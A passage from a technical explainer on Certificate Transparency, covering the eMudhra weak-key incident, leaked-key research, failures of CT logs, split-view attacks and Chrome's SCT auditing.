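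The CAA record would not have stopped Fina. Under the Baseline Requirements, CAs must look up CAA records for the domain names in a certificate, and 1.1.1.1 is an IP address. Even for a domain name, the record would have worked only if Fina had checked it, and Fina had already skipped the check for control of the address.

A CAA record could not have prevented the first certificates in the country-domain hijacks either, because the attackers controlled the DNS that holds it and could remove or replace the record. In the 2019 google.tg case, Sectigo checked for a CAA record before issuing and got back an empty set, which allowed it to proceed.

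Google nevertheless recommended CAA records after the 2026 attacks, because CAs may store the result of a successful domain check and reuse it for later certificates. Rules adopted in 2025 limit this reuse to 200 days, effective March 2026. An attacker who passes the check once during an hour-long hijack could therefore order more certificates after the registry has repaired its records.

CAs cannot store the CAA lookup for nearly as long. Once the real owner's record is back in place, a CA that it does not name must refuse the attacker's next order, even if the earlier domain check is still valid. Naming only the CA may not be enough, because if the owner and the attacker both use Let's Encrypt, a record that permits Let's Encrypt allows both of them to get certificates. Google therefore recommended naming the account as well.

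Google also wants to shorten certificate lifetimes and the period for which CAs can reuse domain checks, which would limit the damage from an unnoticed hijack. It recommended that owners continuously monitor all their domains, including regional ones and those they have registered but do not use. Attackers may prefer these domains because a strange certificate for a company's unused American Samoa domain is less likely to attract attention than one for its main website.

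## eMudhra, 2026: guessable keys and software that does not check the logs

In the earlier cases, people found unauthorised certificates in the logs. When a failure at the Indian CA eMudhra became public in October 2026, investigators found no forged certificates in the logs and concluded that the main browsers had been safe. That is mostly right, but it does not cover the many programs that do not require SCTs.

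eMudhra had created eight intermediate CA keys in April 2025. Six were for signing website certificates and two for the certificates that software makers use to sign programs. Anyone could work out all eight private keys from the public certificates.

### A private key of 4

The keys were of the elliptic-curve type. A private key of this type is a whole number, d, and the public key is a point on a curve:

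```
public key = d × G
```

G is a fixed point that everyone uses, and d × G means adding G to itself d times under the curve's rules of addition. A computer can calculate the result quickly even when d is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to recover d from the result. Trying every number is hopeless if d is random, because the curve that eMudhra used allows about 10^115 values of d.

In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) describes recovering all eight private keys on a laptop in less than a second. The keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Each should have been a random 48-byte number, but the first 47 bytes were zeros. The last byte has only 255 possible values other than zero, so an attacker can compute G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on, and find the point in the certificate after at most 255 tries.

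Whoever has the number can sign a certificate for any website, just as eMudhra could. Greig (2026) points out in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that an attacker still has to intercept the victim's connection to use the certificate.

The certificates passed every routine check because 4 × G is as valid a point on the curve as any other. Another CA, Sectigo, signed the same eight public keys with one of its own roots in May 2025 and evidently did not notice. Testing new CA keys against the first few hundred numbers would have taken almost no computation.

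An early sign of trouble appeared in late May 2025. A CA signs its revocation lists as well as its certificates, and eMudhra published lists for the six website intermediates with signatures that did not match the certificates. Sectigo reported this on 3 June, but eMudhra's mail filter quarantined the message. After a second message, eMudhra blamed a wrong key setting in a manual process and published new lists, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025). If the new signatures were valid, as eMudhra reported, its staff had made them with the one-byte keys.

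eMudhra later said that an error in a script had created weak keys alongside the intended ones, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). That could explain the mismatch, if the strong keys had signed the first lists while the certificates contained the weak ones.

### From report to blocking

A researcher named Wayne reported the keys on Saturday 17 October 2026. As proof, he had signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys. The public disclosure site, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, offers the signed message for download. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) and *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, by Mozilla's Jackson, give the times of the browser makers' first steps. The Dispute Index's *eMudhra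 certificate compromise response dispute* (2026) gives the times of eMudhra's first steps.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October, 18:05 | Google receives the report; Chrome blocks the keys that evening |
| 17 October, 20:06 | Mozilla receives the report |
| 17 October, 21:28 | eMudhra acknowledges the report |
| 17 October, 22:59 | Firefox finishes blocking the certificates |
| 18 October, 09:38 | eMudhra has revoked all eight intermediates |
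| 19 October | Apple devices block them; makers of other software receive a private warning |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them; Google and Mozilla announce the problem |
| 9 November | Apple fixes the command-line tools on Macs |

Chrome could act within hours through its CRLSets, and Firefox downloads a similar list. Chrome's list identified the public keys instead of individual certificates, so one entry covered both the eMudhra and Sectigo certificates for each key.

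### The end of eMudhra's web business

On 22 October, eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to withdraw from the global market for website certificates. The company said it had handled the matter diligently. The next day, Chrome and Mozilla complained that it was slow to answer their questions, some of which had been unanswered since 20 October. On 26 October, eMudhra apologised for the flaw and promised an independent review. Hochstein (2026) writes in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* that the company hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. The Indian government also ordered an investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026).

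On 7 November, eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates. Their keys were a different type, RSA, and were not weak, but eMudhra had made them at the same ceremony on 30 April 2025. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026) explains that all 16 private keys had passed through the memory of a Python program outside the hardware security module. eMudhra therefore could not show that it had followed its own rules for handling keys. It reported no known misuse.

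Chrome had already removed the eMudhra root above the weak keys. In *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), Google's Chrome Root Program said eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to that root. It announced that Chrome would reject any certificate under eMudhra's other root whose earliest SCT was dated after 16 November.

Logging also provides a date that a CA cannot falsify without the log operator's help. A CA could backdate a certificate to evade Chrome's 2018 deadline, but the log writes the date in the SCT.

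The withdrawal disrupted eMudhra's customers. InCommon, a certificate service for American universities, moved to another CA and asked its members to replace the affected certificates by the end of 16 November. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the official incident ticket, links to reports of two Indian government websites that would no longer load.

### What the empty search result showed

The weak keys were open to anyone for more than 17 months. The case for believing that nobody used them against browsers rests on the logs. Suppose an attacker had used the private key 4 to forge a certificate for google.com and wanted Chrome to accept it:

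1. To get the SCTs that Chrome requires, the attacker would have had to submit the forgery to logs run by at least two operators.
2. Each log would have had to publish the entry within a day and keep it.
3. The entry would have named one of the six eMudhra intermediates as the issuer, so a search for those names would have found it.
4. The logs contained no certificates from any of the six.

Therefore, nobody had made a forgery that Chrome would accept. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Firefox, Edge and Safari.

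The search was also unusually easy to interpret because eMudhra had never issued a website certificate from these intermediates, so any entry would have been suspicious. Cloudflare, by contrast, had to pick out Fina's certificates from a huge number of legitimate ones.

The argument assumes that the logs were honest. Two operators could have signed SCTs and hidden the entries, or a thief could have signed SCTs with stolen log keys. The argument also assumes a complete search, and public search services sometimes omit certificates. Google has its own copies of the logs, which makes an oversight less likely. The merge delay is a minor concern, since any forgery logged just before the blocks took effect would have appeared by 18 October.

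The disclosure site's statement that Firefox and Chrome "could not have been attacked" is slightly too strong, because not all versions of them enforced the rule throughout the 17 months. Firefox for Android began requiring SCTs only in November 2025, so an unlogged forgery could have worked there for about six months. Copies of Chrome whose list of logs was more than 70 days old did not enforce the rule either.

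The argument also does not cover the two keys for software signing, because browsers require logging only for website certificates.

### Programs that accept unlogged certificates

Most software that makes HTTPS connections is not a browser. Helme's examples are the download tool curl, the programming languages Python, Go and Java, the JavaScript system Node, the version-control program git, and package managers, which install and update software. By default, these programs trust a list of roots on the disk and don't check SCTs or whether a certificate has been revoked.

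The empty logs are not evidence of whether anyone attacked such programs. An attacker did not need to log a forged certificate meant for curl and had good reason not to. The logs would look the same even if someone had used the keys against curl every day since April 2025.

Nobody knows whether an attack took place. An attacker could recover the keys from a public file without touching eMudhra's systems, so eMudhra's failure to find misuse is weak evidence that there was none. In the DigiNotar case, browsers' revocation queries showed the scale of the attack, but programs that don't check revocation send no such queries.

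Many installers download a script over HTTPS and run it without checking a separate signature, often with full control of the machine. An attacker who intercepted that download could have run any program on the machine. Helme also points to companies' automated build servers, which fetch software components from the internet and hold passwords to other systems.

Tools like curl do not check SCTs because they would need a current list of logs, and an old list would soon cause them to reject good certificates. A browser maker can send fresh data to nearly every copy of its browser each day, while a tool like curl may rely on a file that nobody has updated for months. If it rejected a good certificate during an automatic overnight job, nobody would be there to notice the error and try something else.

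Asking the CA whether a certificate has been revoked is no easy substitute. According to Ferry, Valadon and colleagues in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, an OCSP query adds 100 to 300 milliseconds to a connection and travels unencrypted. An attacker can replay an old "good" answer for up to seven days. An attacker who can intercept the connection can usually block the query too, so the check is reliable only if the program refuses to connect when it gets no answer. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025.

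The operating system could do the checking for all the programs on a machine. Apple already does much of this. Safari, Mail and apps that use Apple's networking software received the eMudhra block automatically, but git and curl on the same Macs did not get it until an update three weeks later.

Revocation data is also available outside browsers. Mozilla compresses the CAs' revocation lists into a database called CRLite, which Firefox updates with about 300 kilobytes a day. Ferry and colleagues queried a 21-megabyte copy of it from the command line.

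Tools could treat SCTs as extra signatures, as Firefox does. Somebody would still have to supply a current list of logs and decide what happens when a machine stops receiving it. Chrome switches the check off when its list is too old. Doing the same in other tools would leave neglected servers unprotected, which are also the machines most likely to have an outdated list of roots.

In October 2026, each project had to release its own fix instead. The disclosure site lists more than 20, including several versions of Linux, Go, Node and Python's package installer. Where software could not block a single intermediate, Jackson advised its makers to consider removing the whole root. Mozilla removed the root from the list it supplies to other programs, and warned that those programs would be unable to reach some legitimate servers until the servers changed certificates. As with DigiNotar, removing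 one root was not always enough, because the weak keys also had a valid chain to Sectigo's root.

### Finding the owners of leaked keys

Ordinary websites lose control of private keys far more often than CAs do, for instance when a programmer accidentally publishes one with some code. A leaked key does not identify its owner. Ferry and colleagues at Google and GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, used the logs to find which websites leaked keys belonged to.

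They started with 945,560 different private keys that GitGuardian had collected since 2021 from public code on GitHub and from software packages on Docker Hub. A private key determines its public key, so they hashed each public key and looked for the same hash among the certificates in Google's historical copies of the logs.

The search matched 42,690 keys to 139,767 certificates. The other 95% of the keys had no match, and many of those were for other purposes, such as remote logins, private networks or software tests.

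On 12 September 2025, 2,622 of the matched keys still had unexpired certificates. CAs had revoked only 80 of these certificates, and listed key compromise as the reason for three of them. About a fifth of the keys leaked on GitHub had been public for two years or more.

Warning the owners was harder than finding the certificates. The team sent more than 4,300 e-mails to 1,706 recipients, including 19 governments and a company that runs a CA, and had received 54 replies by October 2025. Only 36% replied even among the companies it had identified with near certainty. CAs would not pass on their customers' contact details, but most offered to revoke the certificates if the team proved it had the keys. The team submitted 2,193 certificates to nine CAs.

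By January 2026, 1,534 of the 2,622 certificates had expired and CAs had revoked 484. At least 162 were still valid, and the true number may be higher because owners often keep the same key when they renew a certificate. One leaked key appeared in 4,614 certificates over three years. Shorter certificate lifetimes will therefore help only if owners also change their keys.

Attackers can also search the logs for leaked keys. The team estimates that an outsider would need about two months to copy the full history, so a determined group could do it. But the keys were already public, and without the logs the owners and CAs would have had much more trouble finding out which certificates to replace.

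Ferry and colleagues propose a separate public log of compromised keys, which CAs would check before signing a certificate. This would stop owners from renewing a certificate with a reported key, but it would not have stopped eMudhra and Sectigo from signing certificates for eMudhra's keys, because nobody had reported those keys at the time.

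## Logs that failed

The argument that nobody used eMudhra's keys against browsers depends on logs publishing every certificate they sign an SCT for, and some logs have not done so. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Sixteen were fatal, meaning that browsers stopped relying on the log for new certificates.

| Failure | Cases | Fatal |
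|---|---|---|
| SCT signed, certificate never added | 6 | 6 |
| Merge deadline missed | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Tree head that contradicts the entries or another tree head | 4 | 4 |
| Data lost | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty entry | 1 | 1 |
| Private key exposed | 1 | 1 |

### Admission and retirement

An operator who wants Chrome to accept a log applies to Google, which monitors the log for a trial period, normally 30 days. Google asks the operator to accept certificates from a test root, so that Google can submit test certificates and time how long they take to appear. According to Google Chrome's log policy, Google also checks that the log looks the same "from every point of view". Acer says the standard is 99% availability and 100% correctness. Apple runs a similar trial for its own list.

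A log that passes is "qualified", but CAs should wait another 70 days before using it. By then, any copy of Chrome whose log list does not yet include it will have stopped enforcing the rule on SCTs.

Operators can close a log to new certificates at any time. Google then publishes the log's final size, so anyone can see if it grows again. If a log breaks the rules badly or repeatedly, Chrome retires it. CAs can then no longer use its SCTs to meet Chrome's requirements for new certificates. Its older SCTs still count, since only one SCT per certificate has to come from a log in good standing. Chrome drops the log once all its certificates have expired.

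Certificates carry spare SCTs in case a log fails. Longer-lived certificates need more of them because their logs have more time to fail. Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) explains that Chrome and Apple used to require up to five for a three-year certificate. If all of a certificate's logs fail, the site has to replace it early, though Ayer considered this the least likely of several reasons for early replacement.

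Spare signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) help less when one of the certificate's SCTs is invalid. Feisty Duck reported that Sectigo's Sabre log had issued invalid SCTs. Browsers never count an invalid SCT, so a certificate with only the minimum number of SCTs, including an invalid one, would fail from its first day.

### Two floods, ten years apart

Aviator, one of Google's own logs, missed its 24-hour merge deadline on 16 October 2016. Several high-volume clients had submitted an unusually large number of certificates within six hours, without malice, and the log's protection against flooding failed to switch on. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, reported that the merge delay rose from about 1.5 hours to 26.2 hours. Google's automated monitoring detected the problem. The late entries listed in the report total about 182,500 certificates.

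Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team asked the CT policy forum whether Chrome should retire the log. The failure had given anyone hiding a misissued certificate an extra 2.2 hours. Ben Laurie objected that the policy was impossible to comply with, because a log that receives valid certificates too quickly must either fall behind or turn some away, and both broke it. Sleevi replied that a log could turn certificates away as long as it stayed within its 1% allowance for downtime. Stradling asked, "If Google can't comply with the CT Policy, who can?" He thought retirement would discourage other organisations from running logs.

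Chrome decided not to retire Aviator. Sleevi (2016) argued in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* that zero tolerance would create more risk for log operators than benefit for users. Google still closed the log to new certificates on 1 December, to answer suspicions that Chrome was favouring a Google log. Aviator's existing SCTs remained fully valid, so no certificates stopped working.

A surge in submissions to the Tuscolo log in August 2026 had a milder result. A client known for cross-posting certificates to logs had raised submissions to the log's shard for late 2026 from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. The log's database for detecting duplicates was badly tuned for this load. Shortly after midnight UTC on 9 August, the log began rejecting most submissions.

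An automatic health check found that the latest checkpoint was out of date and paged the operators at 00:28. Valsorda's phone had run out of battery, so a colleague handled the problem alone. The colleague blocked the client's addresses at 00:56, and the log recovered immediately.

People reading the log were unaffected, because its tiles do not depend on the overloaded database. The log also met its one-minute merge deadline, because Sunlight signs an SCT only after publishing the certificate. The flood at Aviator had caused that log to miss its merge deadline, whereas CAs submitting to Tuscolo got an error message and could use another log. The shard stayed in service and its SCTs remained valid. Geomys' *Tuscolo CT log* (2026) shows it adding about two million entries a day at the start of November.

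Ayer recommends that every log wait in this way before returning an SCT. He estimates that 12 to 18 of the 23 failures would not have happened if operators had also stored their entries as plain files and used software that catches configuration mistakes.

### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log and computed a root that did not match the one in the log's signed tree head. Google's Chrome team had also noticed problems.

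Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree. DigiCert said the entry had "shifted one bit" before the log signed the tree head. Ayer then tried flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn, and one of the results was in the tree. Andrew Ayer posted both versions to the forum. In binary, they begin like this:

```
correct hash    10110111 00101110 10111101 ...
hash in tree    10110110 00101110 10111101 ...
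```

Only the eighth of the 256 bits is wrong. Ayer thought a cosmic ray or something similar had probably caused a hardware error.

To see why DigiCert could not repair this, take the eight-entry tree from the explanation of inclusion proofs. Suppose one bit of F, the hash of entry f, flips before the log computes the hashes above it. Call the damaged hash F*:

```
EF*   = SHA-256(0x01 || E || F*)
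EFGH* = SHA-256(0x01 || EF* || GH)
root* = SHA-256(0x01 || ABCD || EFGH*)
```

The log signs root*. A monitor that downloads the eight entries computes F from f and gets the correct root. The two roots look nothing alike because changing one bit of the input to SHA-256 changes about half the bits of the output.

The operator cannot feasibly find an entry whose hash is F* to replace f, because that would mean working backwards from a hash to an input. The operator could easily correct F* and sign the proper root, but anyone who had saved the first tree head would then have two signed statements giving different roots for the same eight entries. Monitors look for such conflicting statements to prove that an operator has rewritten a log.

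If the operator leaves F* in place and keeps running the log, every later root depends on F*, so no monitor can match the log's entries to any new tree head. Nobody can prove that f is in the log either, because anyone holding its SCT would ask for a proof for F, and the tree contains only F*.

Consistency proofs would not have exposed the error, because the log builds them from its stored hashes, including F*, and those hashes are consistent with each other. Inclusion proofs for the other seven entries would also pass. The fault appears only if someone recomputes the root from the entries or asks for an inclusion proof for that certificate. The programs that Valsorda found collecting domain names without checking the tree would have missed it.

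Operators can repair a log if the tree is correct and only the stored copy of an entry is wrong. Ayer notes that the operator of the Nimbus 2018 log made such a repair. Let's Encrypt found 370 corrupted entries in one of its logs and retrieved the correct data from Google's mirror, according to *Oak 2022* (2022).

DigiCert closed Yeti 2022 to new certificates, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. Certificates with SCTs from Yeti 2022 kept working because they also had SCTs from other logs. In 2023, another flipped bit ended DigiCert's Nessie 2024 log.

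### The exposed key at DigiCert

Recomputing roots cannot reveal that someone has stolen a log's private key. In May 2020, an intruder broke into the servers of another DigiCert log, CT2, through a newly disclosed vulnerability in Salt, a program for managing many servers. The managing server was open to the internet because the hosting company had offered no private network when DigiCert set up the log.

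DigiCert itself discovered the break-in the next day. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, wrote that the intruder was using the machines to run other services and did not seem to realise that the signing key was accessible. But DigiCert could not prove that the intruder had not taken the key, so it assumed the key was stolen and closed the log. It had planned to stop signing with CT2 on 1 May, the day before the break-in, but had postponed this.

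Chrome retired DigiCert's CT2 log. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Chrome cannot distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour, so it treats nearly all log incidents as intentional. Every certificate that relied on an embedded CT2 SCT also had one from a log in good standing, so none stopped working. If Chrome had rejected CT2's SCTs completely, millions of certificates would have failed.

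Chrome still counts a retired log's SCTs if they have old dates, so a thief who stole the log's key could backdate new ones. According to agwa.name, this is acceptable because the SCT from a working log ensures that the certificate becomes public. The other SCTs are required because some CAs would otherwise include only one, and their customers' certificates would stop working when that log failed.

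The second signed certificate timestamp (SCT) may provide no protection against an attacker. Anyone with the CT2 log's key and a false certificate from a certificate authority would have needed only one other log to sign an SCT and hide the entry.

### Logs with two versions of their contents

Three other logs or groups of logs signed tree heads that contradicted each other. In 2016, the Spanish CA Izenpe was using the same key for its public log and a test log. Edgecombe (2016, *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*) submitted a certificate to the test log and got back an SCT that Chrome would accept as coming from the public log, where the certificate never appeared. An attacker could have hidden a false certificate in the same way.

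Ayer confirmed the problem the same day and argued that CT would be worthless if an operator could explain away a contradictory tree head by saying it came from a different log. Izenpe later said that the test log was only for development and that the problem affected a single precertificate. Chrome announced the log's removal four days after Edgecombe's post.

Venafi's log failed in February 2017, when an outage at Amazon led the log's recovery system to restore an old backup. For about two minutes, the log gave nine monitors a tree head that did not fit its history. Venafi noticed and restored the correct data. Ayer reported the contradiction to the forum the same day, in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017).

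Laurie wanted to keep the log if Venafi could show that it still contained every certificate, but the log was not kept. Sleevi pointed out that a dishonest log could have signed an SCT for a certificate during the confusion and left the certificate out, and nobody would know until that SCT turned up. Ayer added that monitors would report the bad tree head forever unless someone built a system for revoking tree heads. These objections are convincing, because dishonest operators could also use an exception meant for honest mistakes.

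In November 2020, TrustAsia accidentally connected a test machine to its production system. One of its logs, which then held about 454,600 entries, signed a tree head for only 228,935 entries. Ayer (2020) reported the inconsistency in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* before TrustAsia knew what had happened. Another participant had saved the log's tree heads and found the false one, timestamped less than a second from a genuine one. Chrome retired the affected logs.

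### Why no deliberate deception is on record

Most of these failures were accidents, and routine checks caught most of them. The exceptions are Izenpe's shared key, which an outsider demonstrated with a deliberate test, and the CT2 break-in, which DigiCert found itself. Outside checking has also relied heavily on one person, Ayer, who reported the faults at Venafi, TrustAsia, Yeti 2022 and Nessie 2024.

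Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate split view, in which a log's operator shows different contents to different people to conceal something. Most of the causes Ayer lists involve software design, databases or configuration mistakes. The causes of four failures are unknown, though Ayer thinks those logs probably lost track of certificates they had accepted but not yet added.

Outsiders can't always tell an accidental log failure from a deliberate one. In 2017, WoSign's log was missing certificates for which it had signed SCTs, as it would be if the operator were hiding them. In *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD* (2017), the operator named two possible explanations, a leaked key and a program error. It checked its own servers and concluded that the cause was a program error, but outsiders had to take its word for this.

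The accidental cases were also unusually easy to catch, because the logs served their contradictory tree heads to people who were saving and comparing them. An operator trying to deceive one target would show the false tree only to that target and the normal one to Ayer and Google. The target's browser normally receives only the SCT and doesn't request a tree head, so there might be no second tree head to compare.

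## Logs that show different contents to different people

If a log operator signs an SCT for a false certificate but leaves the certificate out of the log, anyone who holds the SCT can detect the omission by asking for an inclusion proof. A more careful operator makes a second tree that contains the certificate and shows that tree only to the victim. The standard proofs don't expose this attack, which is called a split view.

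### One log with two trees

Suppose a CA signs a false certificate for google.com, and the operator of a log agrees to help hide it. Call the certificate x. The log holds the same eight entries as in the earlier example, a to h, and f is an ordinary certificate for a shop. The operator builds a second tree with x in place of f:

```
public tree      a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
victim's tree    a  b  c  d  e  x  g  h
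```

X is the leaf hash of x. The two roots are:

```
EF            = SHA-256(0x01 || E || F)
public root   = SHA-256(0x01 || ABCD || SHA-256(0x01 || EF || GH))

EX            = SHA-256(0x01 || E || X)
victim's root = SHA-256(0x01 || ABCD || SHA-256(0x01 || EX || GH))
```

The operator signs both roots, each with a tree size of eight and the same timestamp. Google downloads the public tree, recomputes the public root, and finds no unexpected certificate for google.com. The victim asks for proof that x is in the log. The operator sends E, GH and ABCD, and the victim uses them to compute the victim's root, which has a valid signature. Anyone who asks for proof that f is in the log gets the same three hashes and computes the public root.

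Consistency proofs also pass. If Google and the victim both saved the tree head from when the log had four entries, the operator sends the hash EFGH to Google and the hash EXGH to the victim. Each combines the hash they receive with ABCD and gets the root they already have. The proof shows that the first four entries are unchanged, which is true of both trees.

The operator must now keep the two audiences apart permanently. Every later tree head that the victim sees must cover x, or the victim's next consistency check will fail. Even one tree head that reaches the wrong audience can expose the fraud.

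### What two conflicting tree heads prove

A log has only one list of its first eight entries, so it can have only one root of size eight. Anyone who holds both signed tree heads can prove to anyone with the log's public key that the log broke its rules. The proof doesn't require having seen x or knowing which tree came first.

An accuser can't invent this evidence, because only the log's private key can make the signatures. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of transparency logs, credits Chase and Meiklejohn with showing that nobody can frame an honest CT log this way. But the evidence does not establish intent. A thief with the key could have signed one of the tree heads, and Venafi's restored backup produced a contradiction by accident.

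Tree heads of different sizes are weaker evidence that a log is showing people different contents. If the victim's tree head covers eight entries and Google's covers ten, their roots should differ even if the log is honest. Someone has to ask the log for a consistency proof between them. An operator that has shown them different contents cannot produce one, but it can ignore the request, which looks like an outage.

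### Gossip between browsers and websites

CT's designers counted on the comparison of tree heads, which is known as gossip. An IETF draft by Nordberg and others described three ways of doing this, and *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) summarises them.

With SCT feedback, a browser keeps the certificates and SCTs it received from a site and sends them back to that site on every later visit. An attacker usually cannot intercept a user's connections forever, so the real google.com would eventually receive the attacker's certificate. Google would learn little about the user's browsing, since it would receive only certificates for its own name.

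Browsers and websites could also exchange recent tree heads, which the draft calls pollination. A tree head reveals nothing about browsing if everyone has the same one. A log that published a new tree head every second could use them to recognise individual users, so the scheme depends on limiting how many a log may publish. Finally, users could send everything to an auditor they trust, who would then know which sites they visit.

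The most detailed test of tree-head exchange is a simulation in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015). Two of its five authors, including Laurie, worked at Google. In the simpler protocol, a browser attaches its largest tree head to its encrypted requests, and the website replies with its own. If the sizes differ, both ask the log for a consistency proof, and each keeps the larger tree head. They can discard the smaller one because the larger one extends it and can be used to detect any inconsistency the smaller one would have exposed.

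The other protocol avoids most of these requests to the log by also sharing the proofs. Each message contains two tree heads and the consistency proof between them. A bad proof alone would be poor evidence against the log, because logs don't sign proofs and a malicious website could have sent it to discredit the log.

The simulation covered a year of web traffic in 112 countries. It assumed that 0.1% of users took part, or about 2.5 million people, along with 287 popular websites. The simpler protocol added connections to the log equal to 8.58% of the participants' HTTPS connections. Passing the proofs around cut this to 0.0058%. On average, about 70% of participants then held a tree head from the last 24 hours, compared with less than 22% in the simulation without gossip where browsers remembered which SCTs they had checked. The figure was still 64% when google.com was the only participating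 website.

These figures measure how quickly tree heads spread in a simulation that did not include an attack. Chuat and colleagues argue separately that their protocols would catch one, because a single victim would expose the split by connecting to any participating website outside the attacker's control. If a government intercepted a whole country's traffic, one citizen could expose the split by taking a laptop abroad. Neither argument applies to a victim whose every connection goes through the attacker.

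### Tree heads copied by routers

Dahlberg and colleagues wanted to protect people without changing every browser and website. In their design, routers copy any unencrypted tree head that passes through them. A separate program later fetches its own tree heads from the log and requests proofs that they are consistent with the copies. The program connects through an anonymity network such as Tor, so the log's operator cannot tell who is asking and therefore which tree to show.

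The operator also must not be able to find out which routers make copies. On one of the two devices the team tested, copying ordinary tree heads caused no measurable slowdown, even when they made up all the traffic.

To estimate the coverage, the team traced routes to two log servers for 20 days from about 3,500 networks, which together held 40% of the addresses in IPv4, the older internet addressing system. If the 32 top-ranked networks had copied tree heads, they would have covered 58.1% of this sample for a server at NORDUnet, a Nordic research network, but only 31.6% for Google's server. Routes to Google are shorter because it has machines close to users all over the world. An attacker could get a similar advantage by renting machines near the victim.

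The method compromises little privacy, since tree heads are meant to be public. But it works only if browsers fetch tree heads without encryption. Chrome did not retrieve them from the logs, according to agwa.name (2018), and software makers were already starting to encrypt the DNS queries that Dahlberg and colleagues hoped to read.

### Why browsers did not adopt gossip

Chuat and colleagues expected gossip to play an important role in CT. Three years later, Dahlberg and colleagues found that no gossip mechanism was in wide use, and no major browser has adopted one since.

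Browsers mostly had no tree heads to share through gossip, because they receive signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) instead. To get from an SCT to a tree head that others can compare, a browser has to ask the log for an inclusion proof, and that request leaks browsing history to the log. *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, a Chrome design document (Stark and Thompson, 2020), calls this leak unacceptable.

Gossip would also have required millions of site owners to install new software on their servers by hand, mostly for the benefit of other people, whereas CT had spread without any work from them.

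It was also unclear what a browser should do after a failed check. By then the page has loaded, and most users would not understand a warning about a misbehaving log. The browser has to report the problem to someone, most obviously its maker. But if the maker has to be involved anyway, it can run the whole check itself, without help from websites or other browsers.

Some gossip does take place among specialists. Ayer wrote a small program that passes tree heads from logs to a list of auditors. This can catch accidents like those at Venafi and TrustAsia, but not an operator who shows different contents to a single target.

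### Chrome's sampling of SCTs

Chrome began auditing SCTs in version 90, starting with users of Enhanced Safe Browsing, an optional setting that shares more data with Google for security. These browsers send Google a sample of the certificates and SCTs they encounter, and Google looks for the matching entries in its own copies of the logs. This catches an operator who left x out or put it in a private tree, because Google's copy comes from the public tree.

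DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a plan to extend the checks to everyone who had not switched off Safe Browsing. To protect these users' privacy, Chrome at first sends Google only the beginning of the log entry's hash, not the SCT itself. Google returns the rest of every known hash with that beginning, and the browser looks for its own among them. If it finds no match, it sends Google a full report. Chrome does no auditing for users who have turned Safe Browsing off (DeBlasio, 2023, *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*).

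Chrome samples one connection in 10,000 for SCT auditing, and a browser with the default setting will never send more than three full reports. The Chrome team disclosed these figures in response to questions from Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student at MIT (*Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, 2024). Chris Thompson of the Chrome team expected most users to make few checks or none.

Lehmkuhl also found a flaw in the privacy analysis, in which Google had assumed that the beginning of a hash could belong to any of many certificates. More than 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains, so an observer who guesses among those would usually be left with about two candidates. DeBlasio acknowledged the oversight but thought the loss of privacy was small, because checks are rare, Chrome sends no login details with them, and even two candidates leave the user some deniability.

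The sampling has caught failures, including a missed merge deadline at Sectigo's Sabre log. But DeBlasio, writing in a personal capacity, said that sampling "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack".

### The chance of catching a forgery

If each use of a forged certificate has a probability p of being checked, the chance that all n uses escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

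```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With Chrome's rate of one in 10,000, p is 0.0001:

| Independent uses (n) | Chance of at least one check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 6,931 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 300,000 | more than 99.999999999% |

In the 2011 attack in Iran, browsers at about 300,000 IP addresses encountered DigiNotar's false certificate. If an equally broad attack had reached one Chrome user with auditing switched on at each address, the attacker's chance of escaping every check would have been about one in ten trillion. If only a tenth of the addresses had such a user (n = 30,000), the attacker would still have had a 95% chance of being caught.

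If an attack targets one person, the chance of a check is 0.01% on the first visit to the fake site, and it doesn't keep rising with every visit because Chrome remembers its decision about a certificate. With the default setting, Chrome picks one of the certificate's SCTs at random and may draw again if it later picks another. A certificate with two SCTs therefore gets about two draws, for a total chance of about 0.02% until the browser's memory is cleared. The table's figure of 9.5% for 1,000 visits is wrong in this case because the formula assumes that the checks are independent.

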